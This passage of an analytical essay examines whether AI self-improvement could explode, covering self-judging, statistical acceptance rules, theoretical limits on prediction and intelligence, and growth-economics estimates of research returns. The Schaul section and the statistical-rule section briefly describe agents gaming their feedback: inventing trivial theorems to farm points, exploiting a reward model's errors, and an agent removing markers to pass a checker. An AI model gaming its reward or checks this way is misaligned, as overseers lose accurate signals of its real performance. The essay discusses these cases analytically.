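The condition can be made more exact. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the answers are right, and that the judge accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. The fraction of accepted answers that are right is then

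*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

This is greater than *p* exactly when *a* is greater than *b*, as long as some answers are right and some are wrong. The judge can make many mistakes, provided it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If 30% of the answers are right and the judge accepts 80% of those and 40% of the wrong ones, about 46% of the accepted answers are right.

For the process to continue, the judge must also catch the errors that remain. Suppose instead that the judge accepts every right answer and always misses the same 40% of the wrong ones. The first round raises the share of right answers from 30% to about 52%. If the model then learns to answer in those proportions, the judge accepts all its remaining errors, so the second round brings no improvement. Even a perfect judge can only choose among the answers the model produces, so the model also needs broad enough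 experience to produce good ones.

For some tasks, judging an answer is easier than producing one. Checking a completed sudoku for repeated digits takes less time than solving it. But when a model judges its own open-ended reasoning, it may repeat the mistake it made in its answer. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Huang and others that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse. Chen and colleagues also describe a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. When models revised translations, the text became more fluent, but its faithfulness to the original improved by a smaller amount and less consistently. Self-correction worked better when the model could check its answer against an explicit requirement.

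Measuring the gap requires testing the same model as both author and judge on the same problems. The mathematics experiment in *Hyperagents* measured only judging. An existing automatic grader agreed with human experts on 56.1% of solutions in the full benchmark, and 200 rounds of self-improvement raised this to 60.1%. These figures don't give the size of the gap, because they don't include how often the same model solves the problems, how often it accepts correct solutions, or how often it accepts incorrect ones. A researcher could measure all three on any set of problems with known answers.

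### A statistical rule for accepting changes

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an acceptance rule weaker than proof but stricter than comparing two scores. A system may adopt a change only if it has statistical evidence that the change improves a stated objective. It can search for promising changes by any method, but it has to confirm them separately from the search. A single allowance for error covers the whole chain of changes.

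Limiting the risk of error for each change separately would not be enough. If every test has a 5% chance of approving a useless change, a system that tests 80 useless changes will approve four of them on average. One simple way to keep the chance of approving any useless change to 5% is to allow each of the 80 tests an error rate of 0.0625%. Each test then needs about 2.7 times as many tasks as it would at a 5% error rate to catch a real improvement of a given size 80% of the time.

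Unlike a chain of ever weaker theories, a chain of tests can continue forever. The system could keep the total chance of error within 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and so on. Each test would need more evidence than the last, and the amount would eventually grow roughly in proportion to the number of tests already done. If the allowances shrank more slowly, the amount of evidence would grow more slowly too.

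Wu and colleagues tested their framework in numerical and synthetic experiments, where they could count how often it accepted bad changes and missed good ones. They acknowledge that its guarantees are weaker than those of proof. The rule also certifies improvement only on the objective the designers chose. The agent that removed the markers would have passed, because its score on the checker did improve.

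## Limits set by the environment and by feedback

In noughts and crosses, a player who makes no mistakes never loses. A program can learn to play this way by practising against itself. A designer can then make the program faster or smaller, but no successor will get a better result against an opponent who also plays perfectly. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter argues that a world made up only of such games could have a speed explosion but never an intelligence explosion.

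Chess has a perfect strategy, which is to search every continuation to the end of the game. No computer can do this, so chess programs can keep improving, but only up to perfect play. In other cases the limit is information. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the tosses are independent, nobody can predict more than 60% of them correctly in the long run, however intelligent they are.

An argument for an endless chain of smarter successors therefore needs an environment that keeps rewarding greater intelligence. Good's argument doesn't mention this condition.

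### A measure with a maximum

Shane Legg and Hutter tried to measure intelligence across all environments at once. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−*K*(μ) · *V*(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and μ is an environment, a program that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. *V*(π, μ) is the average total reward the agent collects in that environment, which lies between 0 and 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer can simulate. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million, so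 simple environments count most.

The score can't exceed 1. The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, which means tossing a fair coin for each bit can produce at most one of them. A given program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2^−*n*, which is its weight. The weights therefore add up to at most 1, and no reward total exceeds 1.

AIXI gets the highest score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that this holds if AIXI uses the same reference computer as the measure. No real computer can run AIXI, so real agents can approach its score but not reach it.

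A maximum score of 1 conflicts with Chalmers's requirement that each system be ahead of the last by a fixed amount. If every successor gains at least 0.01, there can be at most 100 of them. If the first system scores 0.5 and each gain is 10%, there can be only seven successors. A system with 100 times the human score can exist only if humans score 0.01 or less. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top of the scale but says he can't rule it out.

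Hutter also shows that changing the scale can remove the upper limit on a score. If *I* is a score below 1, then 1/(1 − *I*) turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000. On this new scale, a chess program that approaches perfection by a fixed date becomes infinitely intelligent on that date, although its play has barely changed. He finds the original scale more plausible for chess.

A small difference in score can still have large effects. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, compares the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, with that of a leading program from 2016. The program should score about 94% in a single game and, if we ignore draws, win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A system close to the ceiling could therefore dominate its rivals almost completely.

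The ceiling is provable, but nobody can measure exactly how far below it a real system is. No program can calculate *K* for every environment, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A system's score also depends on the choice of reference computer, which *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls highly nontrivial. If the computer had a built-in one-bit instruction for chess, for example, chess would make up half the total weight, and a specialized chess program would look very intelligent.

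### Speed without intelligence

Hutter imagines a society of software beings in a simulated world. If engineers speed up the entire simulation, the inhabitants' thoughts and surroundings speed up together, so they notice no change unless they can see the outside world, which appears to slow down. People outside see a year's work finished in a day, but the inhabitants make the same decisions as before. On Solomonoff's timetable, which fits infinitely many generations into four years, the inhabitants would experience an endless future at an ordinary pace.

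If only the inhabitants speed up, they can think longer about each observation, which should improve their decisions, but they receive less new information per hour of thought. A doctor who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait two days for a bacterial culture to grow. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a limited amount of information. If the extra hardware instead runs more inhabitants, each individual's intelligence stays bounded, although the society may produce more inventions per year.

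People outside could record the simulation and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. The inhabitants would also have reason to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise because compression removes every pattern. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from both inside and outside.

This conclusion is strongest for people who only watch the system. If they can also set it tasks, they could ask for proofs of harder and harder theorems and run them through a proof checker. Proofs that passed would be evidence of growing ability, even if the people checking couldn't understand any of them. The method works only for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

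### Why powerful predictors must be complex

An agent has to predict the results of its actions, so limits on prediction also limit agents. Legg proved several such limits in 2006, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. His predictors are programs that read the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows unlimited time, memory and data, but considers only sequences that some program can generate.

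No predictor can learn all of these sequences. For any predictor, we can write a program that repeatedly runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess. If the predictor always guesses 0, for example, the program outputs 1111 and so on forever. This program is barely longer than the predictor, because it only adds an instruction to reverse each guess. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is at most slightly more complex than itself, so a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*.

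Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns a sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever. The theorem applies only to predictors that learn *all* sequences up to a given complexity.

Legg also shows how to build such a predictor. It runs every program of up to *n* bits and follows one whose output matches the digits seen so far. It needs *h*, the number of these programs that keep producing digits forever, to determine how many programs to wait for. No program can calculate *h* for every *n*. If one could, a short predictor containing only that program and the number *n* would learn all the sequences, which the theorem rules out. So a designer has to supply *h*, which takes up to about *n* bits.

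This restricts where a successor's added complexity can come from. Suppose a system without inputs or random numbers writes one successor after another. Anyone could reproduce the billionth successor by running the original system and counting to a billion. The billionth successor is therefore at most about 40 bits more complex than the original, plus a small constant for the instructions. A large increase requires outside information, such as from people, measurements or a source of random numbers. Random numbers add complexity easily, but a random guess at an *n*-bit value of *h* has only a 1 in 2^*n* chance of being right.

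The restriction matters less in practice, because the sequences that require complex predictors take extremely long to generate. Legg proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to produce. By the hundredth digit, this predictor runs about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, which no computer could do. For most practical purposes, faster methods would help a system more than added complexity.

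AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself, shows that a system can improve greatly without becoming much more complex. Its neural network contains millions of learned numbers, but rerunning the training program with the same random numbers would reproduce them all, and a short program can generate those random numbers.

Legg's last theorem limits how powerful a particular predictor can be proved to be. Suppose a theory could prove that some particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits. A program could search through the theory's proofs and print the first such predictor. If the axioms and the search instructions take 1,000 bits, and the number one million takes about 30, the printed predictor has a complexity of about 1,030 bits. But a predictor that learns all those sequences must have a complexity of about a million bits, so the theory can't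 contain the proof. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable theories. More powerful predictors exist, but the theory can't prove that any particular one is that powerful.

Legg requires the theory to be consistent, but he also treats the statement found by the search as true, which requires the theory to be sound. A designer can raise the limit by adding axioms, but only by roughly the number of bits the axioms contain. Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

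### Three conditions for improvement in a closed system

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) asks what an AI agent needs to improve inside a closed system, which receives nothing from outside. An outside observer judges the agent, but the agent never receives that judgment, so it has to learn from feedback generated inside the system. Schaul argues that the agent can master any capability if this feedback is informative and aligned with the observer's judgment, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and resources.

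In his example, the observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when he wrote. The system contains the agent, a proof checker and a collection of statements to prove. The agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement in the collection. It can also keep a list of lemmas, which are smaller theorems that help prove larger ones. Over time it learns to break hard problems into reusable lemmas, until it can prove the hypothesis.

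Small changes to the example make each condition fail. If the agent earns a point only for the final proof, it may work for years without learning which attempts were promising, so the feedback isn't informative. If the agent can add its own statements to the collection, it can earn unlimited points by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on. The feedback is then misaligned, even though the checker never accepts a false proof.

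An agent's experience can become too narrow if it trains only on its own proofs. Suppose that 1% of them use a certain technique and that each round of training uses 100 proofs chosen at random. There is a 37% chance that a round contains no example of the technique, and the agent may then stop using it. If it does, and proving the Riemann hypothesis requires that technique, accurate feedback won't help, because the agent never tries a proof that would be rewarded. The system's capacity is too small if every proof of the hypothesis has a trillion lines and the system can store only a million.

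Schaul sets capacity aside because he expects computing power to keep growing. He bases the conditions on practical experience with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, not on a theorem. They are also so vague that if an agent stops improving, one can always say its experience wasn't broad enough. To test the conditions, a researcher would have to specify beforehand how accurate the feedback and how broad the experience must be.

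The observer can test for bad feedback by copying the agent and giving the copies new tasks. If the agent keeps earning more points while its copies do worse on these tasks, the points no longer track what the observer wants. Schaul thinks none of the usual ways of training language models gives good enough feedback for a closed system. Human ratings reflect what people want but come from outside the system. A model trained to imitate those ratings can work inside it, but an agent can learn to exploit the model's errors. Chen and colleagues likewise trace self-confirming loops and the loss of variety in real systems to weak evaluators.

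Schaul proposes that the agent play many narrow language games, such as debates and negotiations, because one game is easier to score reliably than everything at once. A further critic would judge which games help. This makes the task easier, but somebody must still align that critic. Schaul says it is an open question whether any known signal can keep the process moving toward its intended goal if the agent also invents the games.

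A closed system can become much more capable by working out the consequences of the information it already has, and much of mathematics consists of such consequences. But the system can't discover how many people live in a town unless that information implies the answer.

### Naam's calculation

Even a system with good feedback might improve very little if better designs are hard enough to find. The novelist Ramez Naam made this argument in two guest posts on Charlie Stross's blog. Hertling (2014) replied in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* that the question depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

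Naam's first post, which Gwern quotes, supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design an AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from dividing the square root of 2 (1.41) by 2. But the team had already designed an AI at that level, so the AI, a more capable designer, should be able to design one at least as intelligent as itself. Gwern adds that the AI could copy itself.

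The second post starts from the consistent assumption that a designer at level 1 can create an AI at level 2. If reaching level *I* takes *I*² units of work, the designer can do 4 units. The AI can do twice as much, or 8 units, and so reaches level √8, or 2.83. If reaching level *I* takes *e*^*I* units, where *e* is about 2.718, the designer can do 7.39 units. The AI can do 14.78, which is enough for level 2.69. The table continues both calculations and adds a case in which difficulty is proportional to the level.

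| Generation | Proportional difficulty | Quadratic difficulty | Exponential difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.83 | 3.13 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.99 | 3.15 |
| Limit | None | 4 | 3.15 |

Naam concluded that almost any nonlinear difficulty prevents a runaway, but the calculation assumes that each AI designs its successor from scratch, with a fixed amount of time and computing power. If each AI instead starts from its own design and has to do only the additional work, there is no ceiling in either the quadratic or the exponential case. In the quadratic case, going from level 1 to level 2 takes 3 units of work. An AI at level 2 can do twice as much work, so it adds 6 units to the existing 4. That brings its successor to level 3.16, and the next one reaches 4.41. Later gains approach 1.5 levels per generation. In the exponential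 case, it takes more than 500 generations to reach level 10.

Gwern also objects to the assumption that computing power is fixed, since an AI might obtain more. An intelligence explosion does not have to continue forever to matter, because it could stop far above the human level.

### Worst cases and actual designs

Naam expects exponential difficulty because many real problems have it. One of his examples is the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities, there are already about 6 × 10^16 possible trips. Yet Gwern reports that people have found the exact solution for a case with 85,900 cities, and a trip through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

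These successes are compatible with exponential difficulty, which concerns exact solutions to the hardest cases. A designer of AI only has to find a design that improves on the current system, not solve every design problem or find the best design. Worst-case difficulty would limit successors only if actual design problems were among the hard cases and approximate solutions weren't good enough, which Naam's examples don't show.

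Exponential difficulty is a severe limit where it applies. If a problem with *n* variables takes 2^*n* steps, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about 10 more variables in the same time.

### The refuted hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was a precise conjecture about such limits. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which *n* true-or-false variables must satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each with three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618^*n*. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero.

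In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false, including a computer-checked version. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the new method's running time. Its main factor is 2 raised to a power that grows roughly as *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below *cn* for every constant *c* > 0. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input, producing 14 million tokens in the process.

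The new methods still take longer than polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They therefore leave open whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would prove that P equals NP.

The refutation has no direct practical use for a system designing its successor. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method amounts to trying every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the method will never beat those that practical 3-SAT solvers already use.

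It does remove a premise from theoretical arguments. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show, for example, that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time in the worst case. That result now needs another justification, as does any claim about the limits of AI that relies on it.

The refutation also weakens one common reason for believing that a problem is hard, which is that many people have looked for a fast method and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists this among the reasons for thinking that P doesn't equal NP. People had also failed to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years. Such failures are evidence about what human researchers can find, but the argument about successors concerns designers that are better than them.

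Even a proof that P doesn't equal NP would concern only worst cases, which may be harder than the problems that come up in designing actual AI systems. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that machines wouldn't need a fast method for every NP problem to surpass people, only better imperfect methods than ours. How quickly AI design gets harder is an empirical question, and one can study it by comparing the effort researchers put in with the improvements they get.

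## Diminishing returns and the growth model of AI research

Economists who compare research effort with research progress usually find that each further gain takes more work. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad uses this finding to argue against an intelligence explosion. Models from growth economics incorporate the finding, but an explosion may or may not occur in them, because the improving AI also supplies a growing share of the research effort.

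### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He rejects the claim that AI's intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours.

Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to produce an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, a quantity takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most defenders of the idea have hyperbolic growth in mind, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the quantity becomes infinite by a fixed date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Such growth also has to last. In 1960, researchers extended the trend in world population and calculated that the population would become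 infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow this way. One is that a claim this unusual starts out improbable and needs strong evidence. Another is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back, where the fish that live near the surface and bite easily are caught first, leaving the deep, wary ones. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

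Thorstad accepts that AI researchers could handle a large stock of existing knowledge better than people, which removes one cause of falling research productivity. But he thinks productivity falls mainly because the remaining problems are harder, whoever works on them.

He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. If an AI can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they can't keep shrinking for long.

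His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in playing strength.

This last argument depends on the scale. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) converts the ratings of the chess program Stockfish into software efficiency, which is how little computing power a program needs for a given level of play. In its formula, every 99-point gain in rating corresponds to a doubling of efficiency. A program that gains 99 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in efficiency. Efficiency is the more useful scale for the speed of AI research because it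 determines how much work a given computer can do.

Thorstad also rejects Chalmers's use of Turing as evidence for the proportionality thesis. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large returns would continue through many generations of AI. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but far less able to design a computer.

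### Why harder ideas need not stop an explosion

Thorstad's best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in semiconductors, meaning the growth rate that a given amount of research sustains, fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed roughly steady, research effort must have risen about eighteen-fold.

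In those 43 years, however, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of research effort. Suppose that transistors could do chip research, so that twice as many transistors meant twice the research effort. The industry would then have gained research capacity about five times as fast as it needed to keep Moore's law going, and progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting much harder to find.

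In Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole United States economy, by contrast, a doubling of research effort brought only about a third of a doubling in productivity, the output that the economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. If that productivity were the only source of new research effort, progress would slow down.

The returns to research, *r*, distinguish these two cases. For AI, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate its effect with AIs that write research papers on a fixed stock of hardware. At first, one AI writes one paper a month. After two papers, its efficiency has doubled, so the same hardware can run two AIs.

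Suppose that each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs six papers, which two AIs write in three months. The third needs 18, which four AIs write in four and a half months. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months and the third about 1.1, and all the later doublings would also fit within the first eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows down only if each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the last, and it speeds up if each needs less than twice as many.

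Eth and Davidson call the second case a software intelligence explosion, an acceleration of AI progress that sustains itself with no additional hardware or human researchers.

### The law of motion

The economist Charles Jones introduced the usual mathematical model of such processes in 1995. In the form that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies to AI, it is

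*dA*/*dt* = *δ* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *dA*/*dt* is how fast it rises, *R* is research input and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how well research effort adds up. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

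growth rate of *A* = *δ* · *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If *β* is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by about 29% every time technology doubles.

This is a more exact version of a formula Bostrom uses, in which the rate of change is the effort applied divided by the resistance to improvement. Thorstad objects that Bostrom never shows resistance would stay low for long. In Jones's model, resistance doesn't have to stay low, as long as effort rises faster than resistance does.

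With human researchers, effort grows only as fast as people train and hire more of them. If their number grows at a steady rate, technology settles into growing at *λ*/*β* times that rate, and this ratio is *r*. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that *A* is the efficiency of its software. Twice the efficiency allows twice as many copies to run on the same hardware, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R* gives a growth rate proportional to

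*A*^*λ* / *A*^*β* = *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

If *λ* is greater than *β*, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as technology advances. If they are equal, growth stays exponential, and if *λ* is smaller, growth slows down. An explosion therefore requires *r* = *λ*/*β* to be greater than 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, this factor is about 0.933, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15, times as long as the first. With *λ* = 0.4 and the same *β*, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and the total time grows without limit. The table gives the time each process needs, counting the first doubling as one unit.

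| Improvement in software | *λ* = 0.6 (*r* = 1.2) | *λ* = 0.5 (*r* = 1) | *λ* = 0.4 (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About 1,000 times | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| About 1 million times | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| About 1 billion times | 13.1 | 30 | 97.5 |
| No limit | 14.9 | Never | Never |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three columns. The only difference is how well additional researchers add to progress.

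The processes also stay fairly close for the first thousandfold improvement, so a value of *r* slightly below 1 wouldn't make progress slow in any ordinary sense. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. They compare this very roughly with the pace of AI progress when they wrote, including gains from hardware. If the first doubling still takes a month but *r* is 3, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and under 8 days.

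These last figures assume that research effort adds up perfectly, so that *λ* is 1. In general, *r* determines whether growth speeds up, but the difference between *λ* and *β* determines how strongly. With *λ* = 0.06 and *β* = 0.05, *r* is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 0.7% less time than the last, and the whole series of doublings takes about 145 times as long as the first one.

The growth model already influences safety planning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) cite research on economic growth models to support their view that runaway feedback is plausible. Their group at Google DeepMind therefore plans for a period with very little calendar time to notice new problems and react.

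### Published estimates of the returns

Estimating *r* requires one data series for research input and another for the resulting technology. The quickest method is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research input. This works if both have grown at steady rates for a long time, but it can mislead otherwise. For example, if research effort stays constant, technology keeps improving, though more and more slowly, and the division gives an infinite *r*.

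Erdil and colleagues' best data were for Stockfish, with 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers completed per day on Fishtest, the program's main testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives an *r* of about 2.4. Fitting the whole law of motion gave *λ* = 0.39, *β* = 0.48 and an *r* of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. If Stockfish's efficiency had been the only source of additional tests, the simple method would have predicted an explosion, while the fitted model implies that each doubling of efficiency would have taken about 6% longer than the last.

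For four other kinds of software, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They started from a very wide range of possible values for *r*, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and used that rate to narrow it. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled every nine months on average from 2012 to 2022. Using the number of people who wrote papers on vision and deep learning as the research input, they estimated a median *r* of 1.44, with a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42.

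Erdil and colleagues' highest estimate, 3.54, is for programs that solve logic problems such as 3-SAT. It relies on a rough figure for the rate of progress. Another team had written that better methods contributed at least as much as better hardware, so they assumed that the methods improved at the pace of Moore's law, doubling in performance every two years.

Eth and Davidson started mainly from the estimate for vision, rather than fitting the model to new data, and adjusted it upward twice. Improvements made after a model's main training, such as better software around it, might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Gains in what AI can do, as opposed to how efficiently it does it, might plausibly double it again. Their best guess is that *r* lies between about 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. The first adjustment assumes that effort on these later improvements grew no faster than effort on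 training. It may well have grown faster, since research in a new field starts from a low base, in which case the adjustment is too large.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use *r* together with other quantities, including the initial speed-up from automated research and the distance to the limits of software. Tadepalli lists their central value for *r* as 1.2, from computer vision, along with two estimates that Ho and Whitfill published in 2025, one for language models and one for vision.

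Tadepalli's own estimate measures efficiency by the computing power needed to run a model at a given level of performance. Tadepalli combines four measurements and estimates that efficiency grew by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold. Research staff at leading AI companies grew by 0.86 on the same scale, or about 2.4-fold. The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is therefore 1.07. In simulations that varied both inputs, the ratio was above 1 in 56% of runs.

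| Estimate | Subject | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12, from the standard error |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Logic solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
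| Eth and Davidson | AI software in general | No single value | About 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, as listed by Tadepalli | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, as listed by Tadepalli | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, as listed by Tadepalli | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates are also less independent than they appear in the table. Davidson and Houlden say that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, and Besiroglu also co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*.

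Later papers also differ in which of that study's estimates they use. Eth and Davidson give most weight to its vision estimate of 1.44, while its chess estimate of 0.83 is the only one that Tadepalli includes in a list of published estimates. Readers of the two summaries would come to opposite conclusions about whether the study supports an explosion.

The choice of how to measure research input can matter as much as the data on technology. For vision, a doubling every nine months is 0.92 a year on Tadepalli's logarithmic scale, the same growth that Tadepalli uses for running models. Dividing by the growth in research input gives 1.45 for vision and 1.07 for Tadepalli's case. These ratios differ only because the number of authors on vision grew about 1.9-fold a year, while the staff of leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. Nobody knows which count is closer to the true research input.

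Bloom and colleagues had similar trouble. They left out the falling price of light because they did not know how to count all the relevant research, which included work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Erdil and colleagues quote this explanation.

### What the estimates assume

Concluding that AI progress will explode requires several conditions besides an *r* above 1. The simplest is that AI does all the research, because otherwise the tasks left to humans can slow the rest. The others concern how far the estimates for human researchers also apply to AI.

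**The argument assumes that returns stay high enough beyond the observed range.** The vision data cover about 13 doublings of efficiency. Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must eventually fall to zero, since a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after ten doublings, each further doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, but by then the software is already about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start.

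Thorstad's objection is strongest here, because no measurement of past research can show how far high returns will continue. Eth and Davidson reply that the limit probably doesn't lie just above the human level. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. If the estimate for the brain is roughly right, training efficiency could double six or seven times before AI learned as efficiently as people do. But this comparison doesn't show how much research those doublings would take.

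**The law of motion assumes that many weak researchers can replace one strong one**, because it adds up all research in a single number, *R*. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Likewise, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a much better one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for research as a whole and proposes a model that separates how many tasks AI can do from how cheaply it does them. Within each task, the model still allows a greater quantity of work to make up for lower quality.

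**The argument assumes that adding AI researchers speeds up progress as much as adding human ones.** The estimates come from human researchers, who differ in training and ideas. A thousand copies of one AI might all try the same approach. If that lowered *λ* from 0.6 to 0.4, *r* would fall from 1.2 to 0.8, even though ideas would be no harder to find. Eth and Davidson expect the opposite, since copies can share databases and coordinate more easily than people. One could test this by giving the same research problem to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies and measuring how much faster the larger groups make progress.

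**The technology series measures research capacity.** Chalmers's argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. The growth model partly avoids this problem by requiring that doubling *A* double the research input that AI supplies. Eth and Davidson therefore count a gain in ability as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

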